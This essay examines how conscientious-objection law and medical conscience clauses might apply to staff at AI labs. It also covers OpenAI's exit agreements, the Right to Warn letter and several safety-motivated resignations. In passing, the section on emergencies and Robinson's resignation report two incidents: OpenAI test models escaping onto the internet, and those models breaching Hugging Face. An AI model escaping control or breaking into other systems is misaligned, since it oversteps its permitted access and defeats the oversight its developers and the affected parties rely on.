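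The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computer scientists, tells members to avoid harm and to report signs that a system is dangerous. Under its 2018 code, if nobody can reliably predict a machine learning system's future risks, its developers should reassess those risks frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. Many staff at frontier labs would say that their own products' risks can't be reliably predicted. An older code, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, allows software engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, and forbids managers from punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

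These provisions are most useful to an employee whose manager has asked them to sign something. A tester, for example, could cite them when refusing to certify a model as safe without having seen the results. They are much less useful to someone who refuses to do lawful, honestly documented research that they consider reckless. They offer nothing to someone who objects on welfare grounds, because the harms they describe are to people, property, information, reputation and the environment, and they cover a language model only as a product.

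The codes are also hard to enforce. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but AI researchers do not have to be members, and few need a licence. Courts take a code more seriously when the state regulates the profession. In *Kalman v. Grand Union*, a New Jersey pharmacist lost his job after he opposed a plan to close the pharmacy on a public holiday while the rest of the supermarket stayed open. The trial judge ruled that the regulations and the code of ethics he relied on were not clear expressions of public policy. The appeals court revived his claim, largely because the duty in the code matched the state's rules for pharmacies. California's courts look for public policy in the constitution, statutes and regulations, so the ACM's code alone would probably give a researcher there little protection.

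### The German physicians and the limits of an order

On 24 May 1989 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in the case of physicians who had refused to work on a drug because it could be used in a nuclear war. The drug suppressed vomiting, so an army might have given it to soldiers with radiation sickness. The physicians' objection would almost certainly have failed in New Jersey, where they would have had to cite a law or code against developing such a drug.

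German courts first examine the employer's order. An employment contract usually describes the job in general terms, and the employer fills in the details through instructions. The law requires these instructions to be reasonable, which means the employer must weigh the interests of both sides. Because the German constitution protects freedom of conscience, an employer who knows that a task would cause an employee a serious moral conflict must take that into account. The constitution also protects the employer's freedom to run a business, and judges try to preserve as much of each freedom as they can.

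The court defines a decision of conscience as a serious decision about good and evil that a person experiences as absolutely binding. The employee has to explain the conflict and show that it is real. Judges are then not allowed to ask whether the employee's conscience is mistaken or the issue is important enough.

The Federal Labour Court developed these principles in *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), a case about a Muslim shop worker. The man had joined the company in 1995 and later stocked drinks, including alcohol, in its store before moving to the fresh food department at his own request. In February 2008 the company ordered him back to drinks. He refused, saying his faith forbade him to help sell alcohol, even by filling shelves, and the company dismissed him.

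The court decided that the order was not binding, so he did not break his contract by refusing it. It did not matter that he had stocked alcohol before, that many Muslims might interpret the rule differently, or that he was willing to handle products in which the alcohol had been chemically altered. The judges found it believable that his conscience had troubled him more and more until he decided to follow his religion strictly.

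Even after winning on that point, he could still lose his job, because his contract covered all the work of a shop assistant and he could no longer do part of it. A German employer may therefore dismiss an objector with notice, without alleging misconduct, if it has no other suitable work to offer. The lower court had not established whether the man could have worked with bread or with fruit and vegetables, so the Federal Labour Court sent the case back.

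At that stage, the employee must say which tasks their belief rules out and at least outline what they could do instead. The employer must prove that no such work was available. It must normally offer a vacant post that needs filling, but it does not have to override the legitimate interests of other staff to arrange a swap.

The 2011 ruling is particularly useful for cases in which an employee's beliefs change. Under the 1989 test, employees accept some limits on their freedom when they sign a contract, which could suggest that anyone who might have foreseen a conflict must accept it. The court rejected that strict reading in 2011, because a conflict is no less serious for having been foreseeable. Employees who knew when they signed that they could never do the work generally cannot rely on conscience later. If they did not know this but could have foreseen the conflict, the employer has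 to consider only the obvious alternatives.

Someone who joined a frontier lab already convinced that training frontier models was wrong would therefore do badly in a German court, while someone who reached that conclusion after two years of reading test results would do better. Such cases could arise, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced offices in Munich.

### The tram driver who would not advertise the army

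German courts do not always rule in favour of sincere objectors. In the 1990s, the moral theologian Witschen observed in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit* that the constitution gives freedom of conscience an unusually high rank, but that courts had rarely applied it outside cases about military service.

A recent example is *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), a ruling by Munich's labour court (ArbG München). The city's transport company had painted one tram in camouflage colours to advertise army careers. One driver, whom the state had recognised as a conscientious objector to military service in 1993, wrote to management with two colleagues to say they could not drive it. Management refused to make exceptions. When the tram appeared on his schedule in May 2025, he radioed the dispatcher, who arranged a swap at the end of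 the line. The company reprimanded him.

The judges believed the driver but ruled in May 2026 that he had to drive the tram. They thought the refusal to bear arms was central to a pacifist's belief and an advertisement was peripheral to it. He had also been assigned that tram only once in 21 months. An exception for him alone would have been manageable, but the court thought the company would then have to treat all of its roughly 5,000 employees the same way, including anyone who disliked an advertisement on a bus. His appeal is pending.

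That last argument is weak, because only three drivers had objected. Under the EEOC's regulation, an American employer could not rely on that kind of guess. The court's point about the core and edge of a belief is more persuasive, though it fits poorly with the rule that judges may not assess how important a matter of conscience is.

Applied to AI, the ruling would favour engineers whose work is close to the use they object to. Adapting a model to select targets is about as close to the use of force as software engineering gets, whereas improving a general model that the military also licenses is closer to driving the tram.

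### Italy's opt-out from animal experiments

The Italian Parliament's *Norme sull'obiezione di coscienza alla sperimentazione animale* (1993), usually called Law 413, allows people who oppose violence against all living beings on grounds of conscience to declare an objection to animal experiments. It covers doctors, researchers, technicians, nurses and other health staff, as well as university students. Those who object do not have to take part directly in activities "specifically and necessarily" aimed at animal experimentation.

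Staff make the declaration when they apply for the job, and students at the start of the course. They can withdraw it at any time. A model form published with the law has spaces for the objector's name, date and place of birth, address and the post they are applying for, but not for reasons. The objector hands in two copies and gets one back, stamped or countersigned. A similar form that an Italian university posted, *Fac Simile di Dichiarazione di Obiezione di Coscienza alla Sperimentazione Animale* (2024), also has no space for reasons.

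The employer, whether public or private, must then give the objector other work at the same grade and pay, as far as existing posts allow. Universities must make laboratory sessions with animals optional and offer a way to pass the course without them. The law also prohibits "unfavourable consequences" for anyone who refuses to carry out or cooperate in an animal experiment. It does not list particular penalties, but the phrase is broad enough to include dismissal, demotion or a failed exam.

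Employers have a duty to tell all their staff and students about the right, and there is good evidence that universities have neglected this duty. *Conscientious Objection to Animal Experimentation in Italian Universities* (2017), by researchers in Genoa and Verona, describes a 2009 survey of 128 science faculties by the national bioethics committee, in which 87 said that they informed their students. A campaigning foundation checked the websites of those 87 and found the text of the law on only ten. The researchers looked at all 128 faculties themselves in 2016 and found that 37 displayed the law and the form where students could easily find them, 18 had the information but made it hard to find, and 69 had nothing.

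Some of those faculties may have informed students in lectures or in printed material, and 28 had told the committee that their courses used no animals. Since 2014 Italy has also banned most uses of animals in teaching. Still, people are unlikely to benefit much from a right they don't know about.

Few students seem to have used the opt-out. In the 2009 survey, 12 faculties reported any objections, and two of those said they were rare or very rare. This is limited evidence against the fear that many people will refuse work if opting out is easy, because many students did not know they could opt out, and neither survey counted objections by employees, who are the better comparison for an AI lab.

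### Proof, timing, pay and the fate of the project

In New Jersey, an objector has to point to a rule that someone else has written. In Germany, the objector has to persuade a judge that the conflict is real, and in Italy a signature is enough. Italian objectors have little to gain from abusing this approach, because they still work full time and avoid only one kind of task. A lab could probably accept the same risk of abuse for most refusals. It might want to talk briefly with the employee about their sincerity when the alternative work is much more attractive than the refused task.

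Pierce objected early, when Ortho still had time to change the formula or replace her, and the majority used this against her because no patient was yet at risk. That gives employees a reason to wait until a refusal will cause the most disruption. The Italian rule encourages early objections, so a laboratory learns about them before it hires the person. But it barely covers a researcher who changes their mind ten years later, who would have to rely on the general ban on unfavourable consequences, without a clear right to new duties. The German approach handles late objections best because an employee can object even after receiving the order, although the employer may be entitled to a short period of notice to reorganise the work.

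The timing of objections is particularly important in AI because jobs change quickly. Someone hired to test a model's coding ability may find a year later that the job includes threatening a model with deletion. A lab that accepted objections only from job applicants would exclude most of the people who needed to object.

Italy guarantees the same grade and pay, which goes further than German law, under which the alternative job may come with different contract terms. Even the Italian guarantee might be too narrow for a frontier lab, where much of an employee's pay comes as equity and depends on promotion. Pierce's salary was never in danger, but she left Ortho because she believed her career there was over.

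None of these systems lets an objector stop the research. Ortho continued with loperamide, Italian laboratories still experiment on animals, and a German company can eventually dismiss an objector if it has no other work for them. These cases give little reason to fear that one person's conscientious objection will halt a whole programme.

### Whether the comparison with animals holds for AI models

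An Italian researcher could not use Law 413 to refuse a test that might distress an AI model, because a model is not a living being or an animal. A lab could still adopt a similar rule, and the case for doing so depends on how closely such a test resembles an animal experiment.

Most people accept that animals can suffer, but nobody knows whether a distress test on an AI harms anything. European law requires researchers to get approval before they experiment on animals and to limit the pain they cause, so an Italian objector is refusing to inflict a harm that the state recognises but considers justified. A manager who shares Mustafa Suleyman's view that AIs are not conscious might reasonably worry that an official exemption from distress tests would make the company appear to endorse a belief it thinks is false.

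The Italian right to refuse animal experiments does not depend on how much an animal suffers, or on whether the objector is correct about it. A technician who objects to experiments on fish has the same right as one who objects to experiments on dogs, although scientists disagree much more about what fish feel. Neither has to show that the experiment is unnecessary. Parliament could give objectors this right without agreeing with them, and it continued to permit the experiments. An AI lab could say in its policy that an exemption implies no view about whether models have feelings.

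Someone who refuses work out of concern for a model's welfare could also rely on the German test, since a German judge, like an American one applying *Seeger*, would not need evidence about machine consciousness. The same person would lose quickly under *Pierce*, because no statute or professional code forbids cruelty to a model.

Deciding which tasks the right should cover is a more serious difficulty. It is usually obvious whether an experiment uses animals, and most jobs in medicine and biology do not involve any, but nearly everybody at an AI lab works on models. The Italian law's phrase "specifically and necessarily" suggests a workable limit. A lab could let staff refuse to run tests meant to provoke signs of distress, or to delete a retired model's weights, without exempting anyone from training in general.

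Exempting a tester from a test would also do nothing for the model, because a colleague would run it instead. In animal research, separate European rules protect the animals by requiring scientists to replace them where they can, use fewer of them and cause them less pain. AI labs have no legal duty to do anything similar for their models, so a tester who cares mainly about the model would probably rather have the test changed than be excused from running it.

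## Conscientious objection in medicine

Health systems have written much more detailed rules about refusing work than laboratories have, because a patient may be waiting for the treatment that a doctor, nurse or midwife refuses to give. Most of these rules grew out of disputes over abortion. They usually let clinicians decline to take part in what they think is wrong, on conditions meant to keep the refusal from harming the patient.

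### The usual settlement

The right to object covers only a clinician's own participation. A midwife may decline to assist at an abortion, but she may not stop the hospital from offering abortions or obstruct colleagues who are willing to help.

A clinician who objects to a procedure should tell her employer early, before a patient depends on her. Spain's regions keep registers for this purpose, listing health staff who object to abortion. In November 2026 the health ministry wrote to Andalusia and the Balearic Islands demanding that they set up theirs. They were the only regions besides Madrid without one, according to RTVE's *Sanidad reclama por carta a Andalucía y Baleares* (2026). A register helps a hospital put enough willing staff on each shift. But it is also a list of people's moral beliefs, and objectors may reasonably want to know who can read it.

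The World Medical Association's international code of ethics, revised in 2022, requires doctors to tell the patient about their objection immediately and to provide enough information for the patient to consult another doctor in time.

Many systems require the objector to refer the patient to a willing colleague. In the UK Supreme Court's *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan and another* (2014), Lady Hale called this a general feature of conscience clauses in health care. She said that a professional who has taken on a patient needs a good reason for failing to provide care, and that if the reason is conscience, someone who does not share the objection should take over.

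The right to refuse normally ends in an emergency. If the patient might die or suffer serious permanent injury, the clinician has to help and can object afterwards.

### The British and American statutes

Section 4 of Britain's *Abortion Act 1967* lets people refuse to take part in an abortion under the Act if they object on grounds of conscience, even if an employment contract or other legal duty would otherwise require it. In court, objectors have to prove their objection, though in Scotland a sworn statement is enough. The right does not cover treatment needed to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health. Section 4 does not mention religion, so a secular midwife does not face the question of whether her belief counts as religious, which makes American accommodation law difficult for secular employees.

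The main American laws on conscientious objection in medicine are the *Church Amendments, 42 U.S.C. § 300a-7*, named after Senator Frank Church. Congress passed the first in 1973. They forbid institutions that receive certain federal health funds from discriminating against health staff who refuse to assist with abortions or sterilisations because of "religious beliefs or moral convictions". They also forbid discrimination against staff who have assisted.

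Two clauses apply well beyond abortion. Under the first, an institution with a federal grant or contract for biomedical or behavioural research may not punish health care personnel for refusing, on moral grounds, to take part in "any lawful health service or research activity". The second protects any individual and does not mention health personnel. Under it, nobody has to assist with any part of a research activity funded, even partly, by a Department of Health and Human Services programme if doing so would violate their moral convictions.

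As worded, this second clause could protect a programmer who refused to do one part of a federally funded medical AI project, and the programmer would not have to show that the objection resembled a religion. The clause has no exception for undue hardship or emergencies and imposes no duty to refer. But it would not cover the ordinary work of a frontier lab, which private investors and customers pay for. It is also hard to enforce. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Church Amendments did not give a New York nurse the right to sue her hospital, which she said had forced her to assist at a late abortion. That leaves enforcement mostly to the department, whose main threat is to withdraw funding.

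A lab could usefully copy the protection in medicine for both people who refuse to take part in a procedure and people who agree to. For example, a tester who agrees to run distress tests on a model may need protection from a manager who thinks the tests are cruel.

### Hands-on work in *Doogan*

Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood, Roman Catholic midwives, coordinated the labour ward at the Southern General Hospital in Glasgow. They had joined the ward in 1988 and 1992, and each had told her employer at the time that she objected to abortion. For years the hospital gave any task connected with abortion to other people. The health board then closed another maternity hospital and moved some of its services to the Southern General. The midwives feared this would bring more abortions to their ward, which had about 6,000 births and just under 60 abortions a year.

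The board accepted that the two midwives, Doogan and Wood, need not care for these patients themselves, but insisted that they could still delegate to, supervise and support the midwives who did. Doogan and Wood believed that any involvement would make them accomplices to a grave wrong.

A Scottish appeals court agreed with them. It reasoned that the right exists out of respect for people's convictions and should therefore cover any involvement in the treatment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. Lady Hale concluded that participating means taking part in a "hands-on" capacity. She thought Parliament probably did not have in mind the managers who organise an abortion service, the caterers who feed the patients or the cleaners, although all of them help to make abortions possible.

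The court then applied this test to 13 tasks in the coordinators' job. The table lists the court's answers for some of them, each with a rough equivalent at an AI lab.

| Task on the labour ward | Could the midwives refuse? | Rough equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the call that books the patient in | No | Reserving time on the computing cluster |
| Assigning a midwife to the patient | No | Assigning an engineer to the run |
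| Making sure the midwife gets a break | No | Arranging cover for the engineer on call |
| Covering the break personally | Yes | Taking that on-call shift |
| Advising whether to give another round of drugs | Yes | Advising whether to restart the run from a saved copy |
| Paging an anaesthetist | No | Passing an alert to the engineer in charge |
| Assisting at a forceps delivery | Yes | Repairing the training code during the run |

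By this standard, an engineer who maintains training infrastructure could refuse very little. She replaces broken machines and keeps the network running for every project, which puts her closer to the hospital's cleaners than to its midwives. She would have a right to refuse only if somebody asked her to rescue a particular training run.

This may seem unfair to her, because a large training run depends more on a working cluster than on almost any single researcher. The court drew its line by how close people are to the act, which can differ a lot from how much they contribute to it. But a right based on contribution would be very hard to limit at a lab, where nearly everyone contributes something to the next model.

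Lady Hale noted that, even under the narrow reading, the midwives could still argue in an employment tribunal that their employer should have adjusted their jobs, and that the answer would depend partly on practicalities. A lab could likewise guarantee the right to refuse hands-on work and decide other objections case by case. This would leave room for someone like Eddie Thomas, the American foundry worker, whose line between acceptable and unacceptable work the Supreme Court declined to second-guess.

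The hands-on test also needs adjusting for engineers who direct AI agents. If an agent writes the training code and launches the run, the engineer might not touch either. In an earlier British case, the House of Lords had to decide who terminates a pregnancy when a doctor prescribes the drugs and nurses do much of the rest. It held that the doctor does, because the team works under the doctor's direction. An engineer who instructs agents is in a similar position, so a lab should count giving the instructions as taking part.

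### Sweden and the midwives nobody would hire

Swedish law gives health staff no comparable right. The county of Jönköping employed Ellinor Grimmark as a nurse and paid her a student salary while she trained as a midwife. In 2013, before starting a summer job at a women's clinic, she told the clinic that she could not assist with abortions because of her faith and conscience. The clinic told her she was not welcome, then or later. A second clinic first said her objection would be no problem, then refused to exempt her despite a shortage of midwives. By her account, a third clinic offered her a job and withdrew the offer after a newspaper wrote about her. The third clinic offered her counselling to help her come to terms with abortion.

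Linda Steen trained under a similar arrangement in another county, which as a matter of policy employed only midwives willing to perform abortions. When the county's human resources department heard that she had an interview at a second hospital, that hospital cancelled the interview.

Both women lost at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Grimmark v. Sweden* (2020), the judges accepted that the clinics had interfered with Grimmark's freedom of religion, but they found the interference proportionate. Sweden had promised abortion services nationwide and had to make sure that health staff's conscientious objections did not prevent patients from getting them. Grimmark had "voluntarily chosen" to become a midwife, knowing what the work involved, and she could keep her job as a nurse. The court gave nearly identical reasons in *Steen v. Sweden* (2020).

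The two decisions are fairly thin, although Barke (2020) called them ground-breaking. A committee of three judges dismissed both complaints as manifestly ill-founded, and Corsalini criticises the court for doing so without thoroughly balancing the midwives' rights against the state's duties. Neither decision discusses in any detail whether the clinics could have given the abortions to other midwives. The decisions allow a European country to refuse an exemption but do not require it to.

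In the Swedish case, the court let the clinics require staff to do every part of the job because women were entitled to a service. An AI lab would have trouble using the same justification, since nobody is entitled to a more capable language model.

### Savulescu, Wicclair and the choice of a profession

The philosopher Julian Savulescu would go further than the Swedish clinics. In *Conscientious objection in medicine*, a 2006 article in the *British Medical Journal*, he argued that people should not be doctors if their values stop them from providing lawful and beneficial care. He thought a patient's treatment should depend on the law, the available resources and the patient's own wishes, not on which doctor is on duty. He also asked why religious values should count for more than others. He gave the example of an intensive care doctor who refuses to treat people over 70 because he sincerely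 believes they have had their fair share of life, a refusal no hospital would allow.

Savulescu and the bioethicist Udo Schuklenk developed the argument in 2017. Doctors volunteer for their profession, and society gives it a monopoly on services people badly need. In their view, doctors cannot keep the monopoly and also choose which services to withhold.

*Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (Mark Wicclair, 2011) rejects both the "incompatibility thesis", which holds that conscientious objection is incompatible with clinicians' professional obligations, and the opposite view that clinicians may refuse anything, including information and referral. Wicclair defends a limited right to refuse because moral integrity matters to people. Someone who acts against their deepest convictions may feel guilty, lose self-respect, and gradually become less sensitive to moral questions in general. A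 profession has reason to avoid harming its members in this way. But the right gives way when a refusal would discriminate against patients, deny them information or timely care, or place an excessive burden on them or on colleagues.

Wicclair's best reply to the argument about choice is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. People who enter medicine accept the duties of a doctor, but the dispute is about whether those duties include personally performing every lawful procedure. Doctors who enter under a rule that allows exemptions never agreed to give them up. The case of Doogan and Wood supports him, since they chose their ward when the hospital was working around their objection, and the hospital changed the arrangement later.

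The best reply from Savulescu's side is that protecting a doctor's integrity often burdens the patient instead of the doctor. A doctor can move to a specialty that never raises the issue, but a pregnant woman in a small town may have no other doctor. Wicclair's limits are supposed to prevent this, so the disagreement depends partly on whether hospitals can enforce them.

At an AI lab, the argument about choice has little force against staff whose jobs have changed since they were hired.

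### Referral as complicity

Many objectors reject the duty to refer because they think referring makes them part of the wrong. If abortion is the killing of an innocent person, they argue, sending the patient to someone who will perform it is helping to kill. Barbara Janaway, a secretary at an English health centre, refused even to type a doctor's letter referring a patient to a hospital for a possible abortion. The House of Lords held in 1988 that section 4 did not protect her, because typing the letter was not part of the treatment.

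Defenders of referral answer that the patient and the second doctor both make their own decisions, and that the patient could usually find that doctor without help. They also point out that the objector has power over the patient. A doctor who will neither treat her nor tell her where to go may prevent her from getting treatment, which goes beyond declining to take part. In 2019 Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted that a duty to make an "effective referral" limited religious doctors' freedom, but upheld the duty because it protected patients' access to care.

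The objector's best response is that another person's free choice doesn't always remove one's own responsibility. Someone who won't commit a robbery but recommends a reliable robber has still done something wrong. So referral can be complicity if the procedure is as bad as the objector thinks, but the example doesn't show that a health system, which has decided the procedure is lawful, must let the patient bear the consequences of the objector's belief. The American Medical Association's code offers a partial compromise. Doctors should generally refer, but those whose deeply held beliefs forbid it should give patients impartial guidance on how to find out about their options.

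Labs can mostly avoid this problem because, while a doctor may be alone with the patient, a tester has a manager who can find a replacement. The tester need only say which test they will not run and hand over any notes and access the next person needs. Some objectors will think even that is too much, but withholding the notes would obstruct a colleague.

### Italy, where most gynaecologists object

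A right to refuse could still cause serious trouble if most people used it. *Quotas*, a paper proposing limits on the share of objectors, finds little evidence of harm to access in countries where few clinicians object, but notes that the data are often poor. A 1998 survey of 131 British trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology suggests that a count of objectors can mislead: 31% objected to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, but 88% of all the trainees would take part in one for a fetal abnormality. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a large abortion provider, avoids the problem of refusals by not employing objectors.

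Italy is the hardest test of conscientious objection in medicine. Law 194 of 1978 legalised abortion in the first 90 days of pregnancy and let health staff refuse to take part on grounds of conscience. Only gynaecologists may carry out the procedure. The latest official figures, in the Ministero della Salute's *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (2026), cover 2023. That year, 57.1% of gynaecologists, 35.1% of anaesthetists and 30.9% of non-medical staff were registered as objectors. The share of gynaecologists had fallen from 60.5% in 2022.

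The ministry denies that these numbers cause a shortage. Between 2014 and 2023 the annual number of abortions fell by about a third, to 65,746, while the number of gynaecologists willing to perform them rose by about a third, to 1,900. These gynaecologists performed an average of 0.8 abortions a week each, compared with 3.1 in 1983. In 2023, 80.4% of women had the abortion within two weeks of receiving the certificate they needed, up from 59.6% in 2011. The ministry concludes that any remaining problems probably come from how regions organise the service, not from the number of objectors.

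Many observers disagree. *The no correlation argument*, a 2017 paper on the government's use of these statistics, describes two decisions in which the European Committee of Social Rights found that Italy had violated the right to health. The committee thought that objection had made safe and legal abortion inaccessible to most Italian women. In September 2026 the trade union CGIL still listed the consequences of objection, along with shortages of staff and facilities, among the obstacles women face, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Aborto. Cgil* (2026).

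Some of the critics' figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones. *The "architecture of distancing"*, a 2026 paper, estimates that 21,000 women a year have to leave their region for an abortion, which would be nearly a third of all abortions in 2023. The ministry counted 3,451 who did so. The paper also describes waits that often exceed four weeks, but in the ministry's data only 3% of women waited that long.

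The national averages are still less reassuring than the ministry suggests. Only 61.1% of hospitals with an obstetrics or gynaecology department performed abortions, and in Campania, the region around Naples, 18 of 66 did. In Molise, a small southern region, a single hospital provided them, and each willing gynaecologist performed 5.9 a week. Much of the improvement in waiting times also seems to come from the rapid growth in the use of abortion pills. About 90% of women who used the pills had them within two weeks, compared with 66% of those who had the main surgical procedure.

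The official waiting time also starts only when a woman receives her certificate, so it can miss the time she spends looking for a doctor who will help. *Gestational age limits for abortion and cross‐border reproductive care in Europe* reports an interview with an Italian woman called Sveva, who said she lost three weeks before she found a doctor who did not object. By then she had passed the legal limit. Neither her case nor the ministry's figures can show how common such delays are.

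*The impact of conscientious objection on voluntary abortion in Italy* (Charrier, Bo and colleagues, 2022) compares the workload of willing gynaecologists with what it would be if every gynaecologist took a share. This comparison is more informative than the average number of abortions. By this measure, Italy's willing gynaecologists did about 2.3 times their even share in 2023. That may be manageable when it amounts to one abortion a week, but it is much harder on the staff of Molise's only hospital.

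The evidence fits local shortages better than a national breakdown. It can't fully separate the effects of objection from those of bad organisation, because Italian law requires regions to guarantee the service despite objections, if necessary by moving willing staff between hospitals. Some hospitals with no willing gynaecologist of their own did provide abortions in this way. Outsiders also struggle to check how well the regions do this. Sky TG24's *I dati sull'aborto?* (2026) reports that people still have to file freedom-of-information requests for data that should already be public.

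The number of people willing to do each essential task is more useful to a lab than the overall objection rate. If only 5% of staff objected, but they included both of the people who could run a particular test, the lab would have no one to run it.

### When no patient is waiting

Savulescu's strongest argument mostly does not apply at an AI lab. An engineer who refuses to work on a training run delays a product and may annoy colleagues, but leaves nobody without medical care. AI researchers also have no legal monopoly, so they do not have the duty to serve the public that doctors take on in exchange for theirs. Many who refuse do so because they believe the work itself endangers the public.

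Safety testing is the main exception. If a tester refuses to check whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and nobody else does, the people at risk are outside the company and don't know about the refusal. A patient whose doctor refuses to treat her at least knows she needs another doctor. So a lab has good reason to be stricter than a hospital about handing over refused work, and to require the objector to tell someone with authority over the release that the test has not been done.

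A lab can delay a model's release until it finds someone willing to test it, whereas a hospital usually can't delay care for a pregnant patient in the same way. Any rule requiring AI staff to act against their conscience in an emergency should therefore be narrow. It could apply if a model had escaped onto the internet, as OpenAI's test models did in July 2026, and the only engineer on shift who could shut it down thought doing so would wrong the model. It would not apply just because the company wanted to meet its own launch date.

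## Resignations, exit agreements and the right to warn

Conscience clauses in medicine exist so that objectors can keep their jobs. Staff at AI labs have no equivalent, and many of the best-known objectors have resigned. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing the equity they had earned there unless they gave up the right to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbade them to criticise the company. The clause lasted for life, and signers could not say that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the promise, could lose their vested equity.

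Some departing employees had only seven days to decide whether to sign the exit agreement. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former staff from the occasional sales at which they could sell their equity, so someone might hold equity worth millions and be unable to sell any of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement so that he could criticise OpenAI later if he needed to. He expected this to cost him nearly $2 million in equity, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth.

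OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Chief executives sign many documents, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the power, but the documents do show that it was part of the company's formal equity terms.

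OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it was releasing them from it, unless the clause also bound the company. Kokotajlo kept his equity. The threat could keep people quiet even if Altman is right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed and then kept quiet.

### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

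On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The four who still worked there all stayed anonymous. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

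- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

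The signers accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once a company had one.

By late 2026 the labs had made the most progress on gag clauses. Anthropic admitted in mid-2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained them. It said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns, and began removing them from its standard agreements. Google DeepMind has done less. Google says it doesn't apply its lifetime clause to former DeepMind staff, but they might reasonably hesitate to trust that over a signed contract.

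Progress on anonymous reporting is partial. California now requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, but none of the three labs appears to offer a route to an independent expert body. Tolerance of open criticism is harder to judge. Several Anthropic and OpenAI employees criticised the industry under their own names in September 2026, which suggests that both companies tolerate it. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, and if their account of the reason is right, OpenAI's tolerance has limits.

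No lab appears to have promised to spare people from punishment if they publish confidential information as a last resort. This is the hardest request to grant, because it lets an individual decide that the other channels have failed, and the evidence they publish might help someone steal or misuse a model. A lab could more easily promise not to punish anyone who takes such evidence to a regulator or an agreed outside expert after failing to get an adequate answer internally.

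### Sharma, Hitzig, Kalinowski and Robinson

Two researchers resigned on 9 February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a letter quoted by HeraldNet that "the world is in peril" and that he had often seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to return to England and study poetry. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, a few days earlier, and people online speculated that the company had sacrificed safeguards to release products faster, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*. Sharma named no incident that could confirm or refute this.

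Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day and explained her reasons in The New York Times. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and she feared that they would give the company a reason to exploit what users had confided. HeraldNet reports that she had lost faith in OpenAI's support for her work on the two outcomes she feared most: a free technology that manipulates its users, and one that benefits only the few who can pay for it. She objected to a public business decision, so readers could judge it without inside knowledge.

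Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined OpenAI from Meta in November 2024 to work on robotics hardware, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She directed her criticism at the process and expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team (Michigan Public, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson first replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the company would keep discussing such issues with employees. Two days after she resigned, OpenAI said in a second statement that Kalinowski had not been head of all robotics, was not a researcher and had not led robotics engineering (The Decoder, 2026).

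David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in the autumn after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he cited the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an example. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted the kind of rigour found at nuclear plants and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't contradict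 Robinson, who objected that the improvements came after the failures.

None of the four appears to have published a confidential document. They gave their opinions on decisions and company culture, the kind of speech OpenAI's old exit agreement prohibited. Under the 2024 terms, Hitzig, Kalinowski and Robinson would each have had to weigh criticizing the company publicly against losing their vested equity. How much any of the four gave up by leaving is not public. Robinson had presumably vested a good deal of equity after three and a half years, so he would mainly have lost future pay.

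### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and called on other staff to rethink their work.

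Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity there began to vest, so he gave up all of it. He kept his equity in OpenAI but attacked OpenAI just as severely. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his posts were not a report of misconduct.

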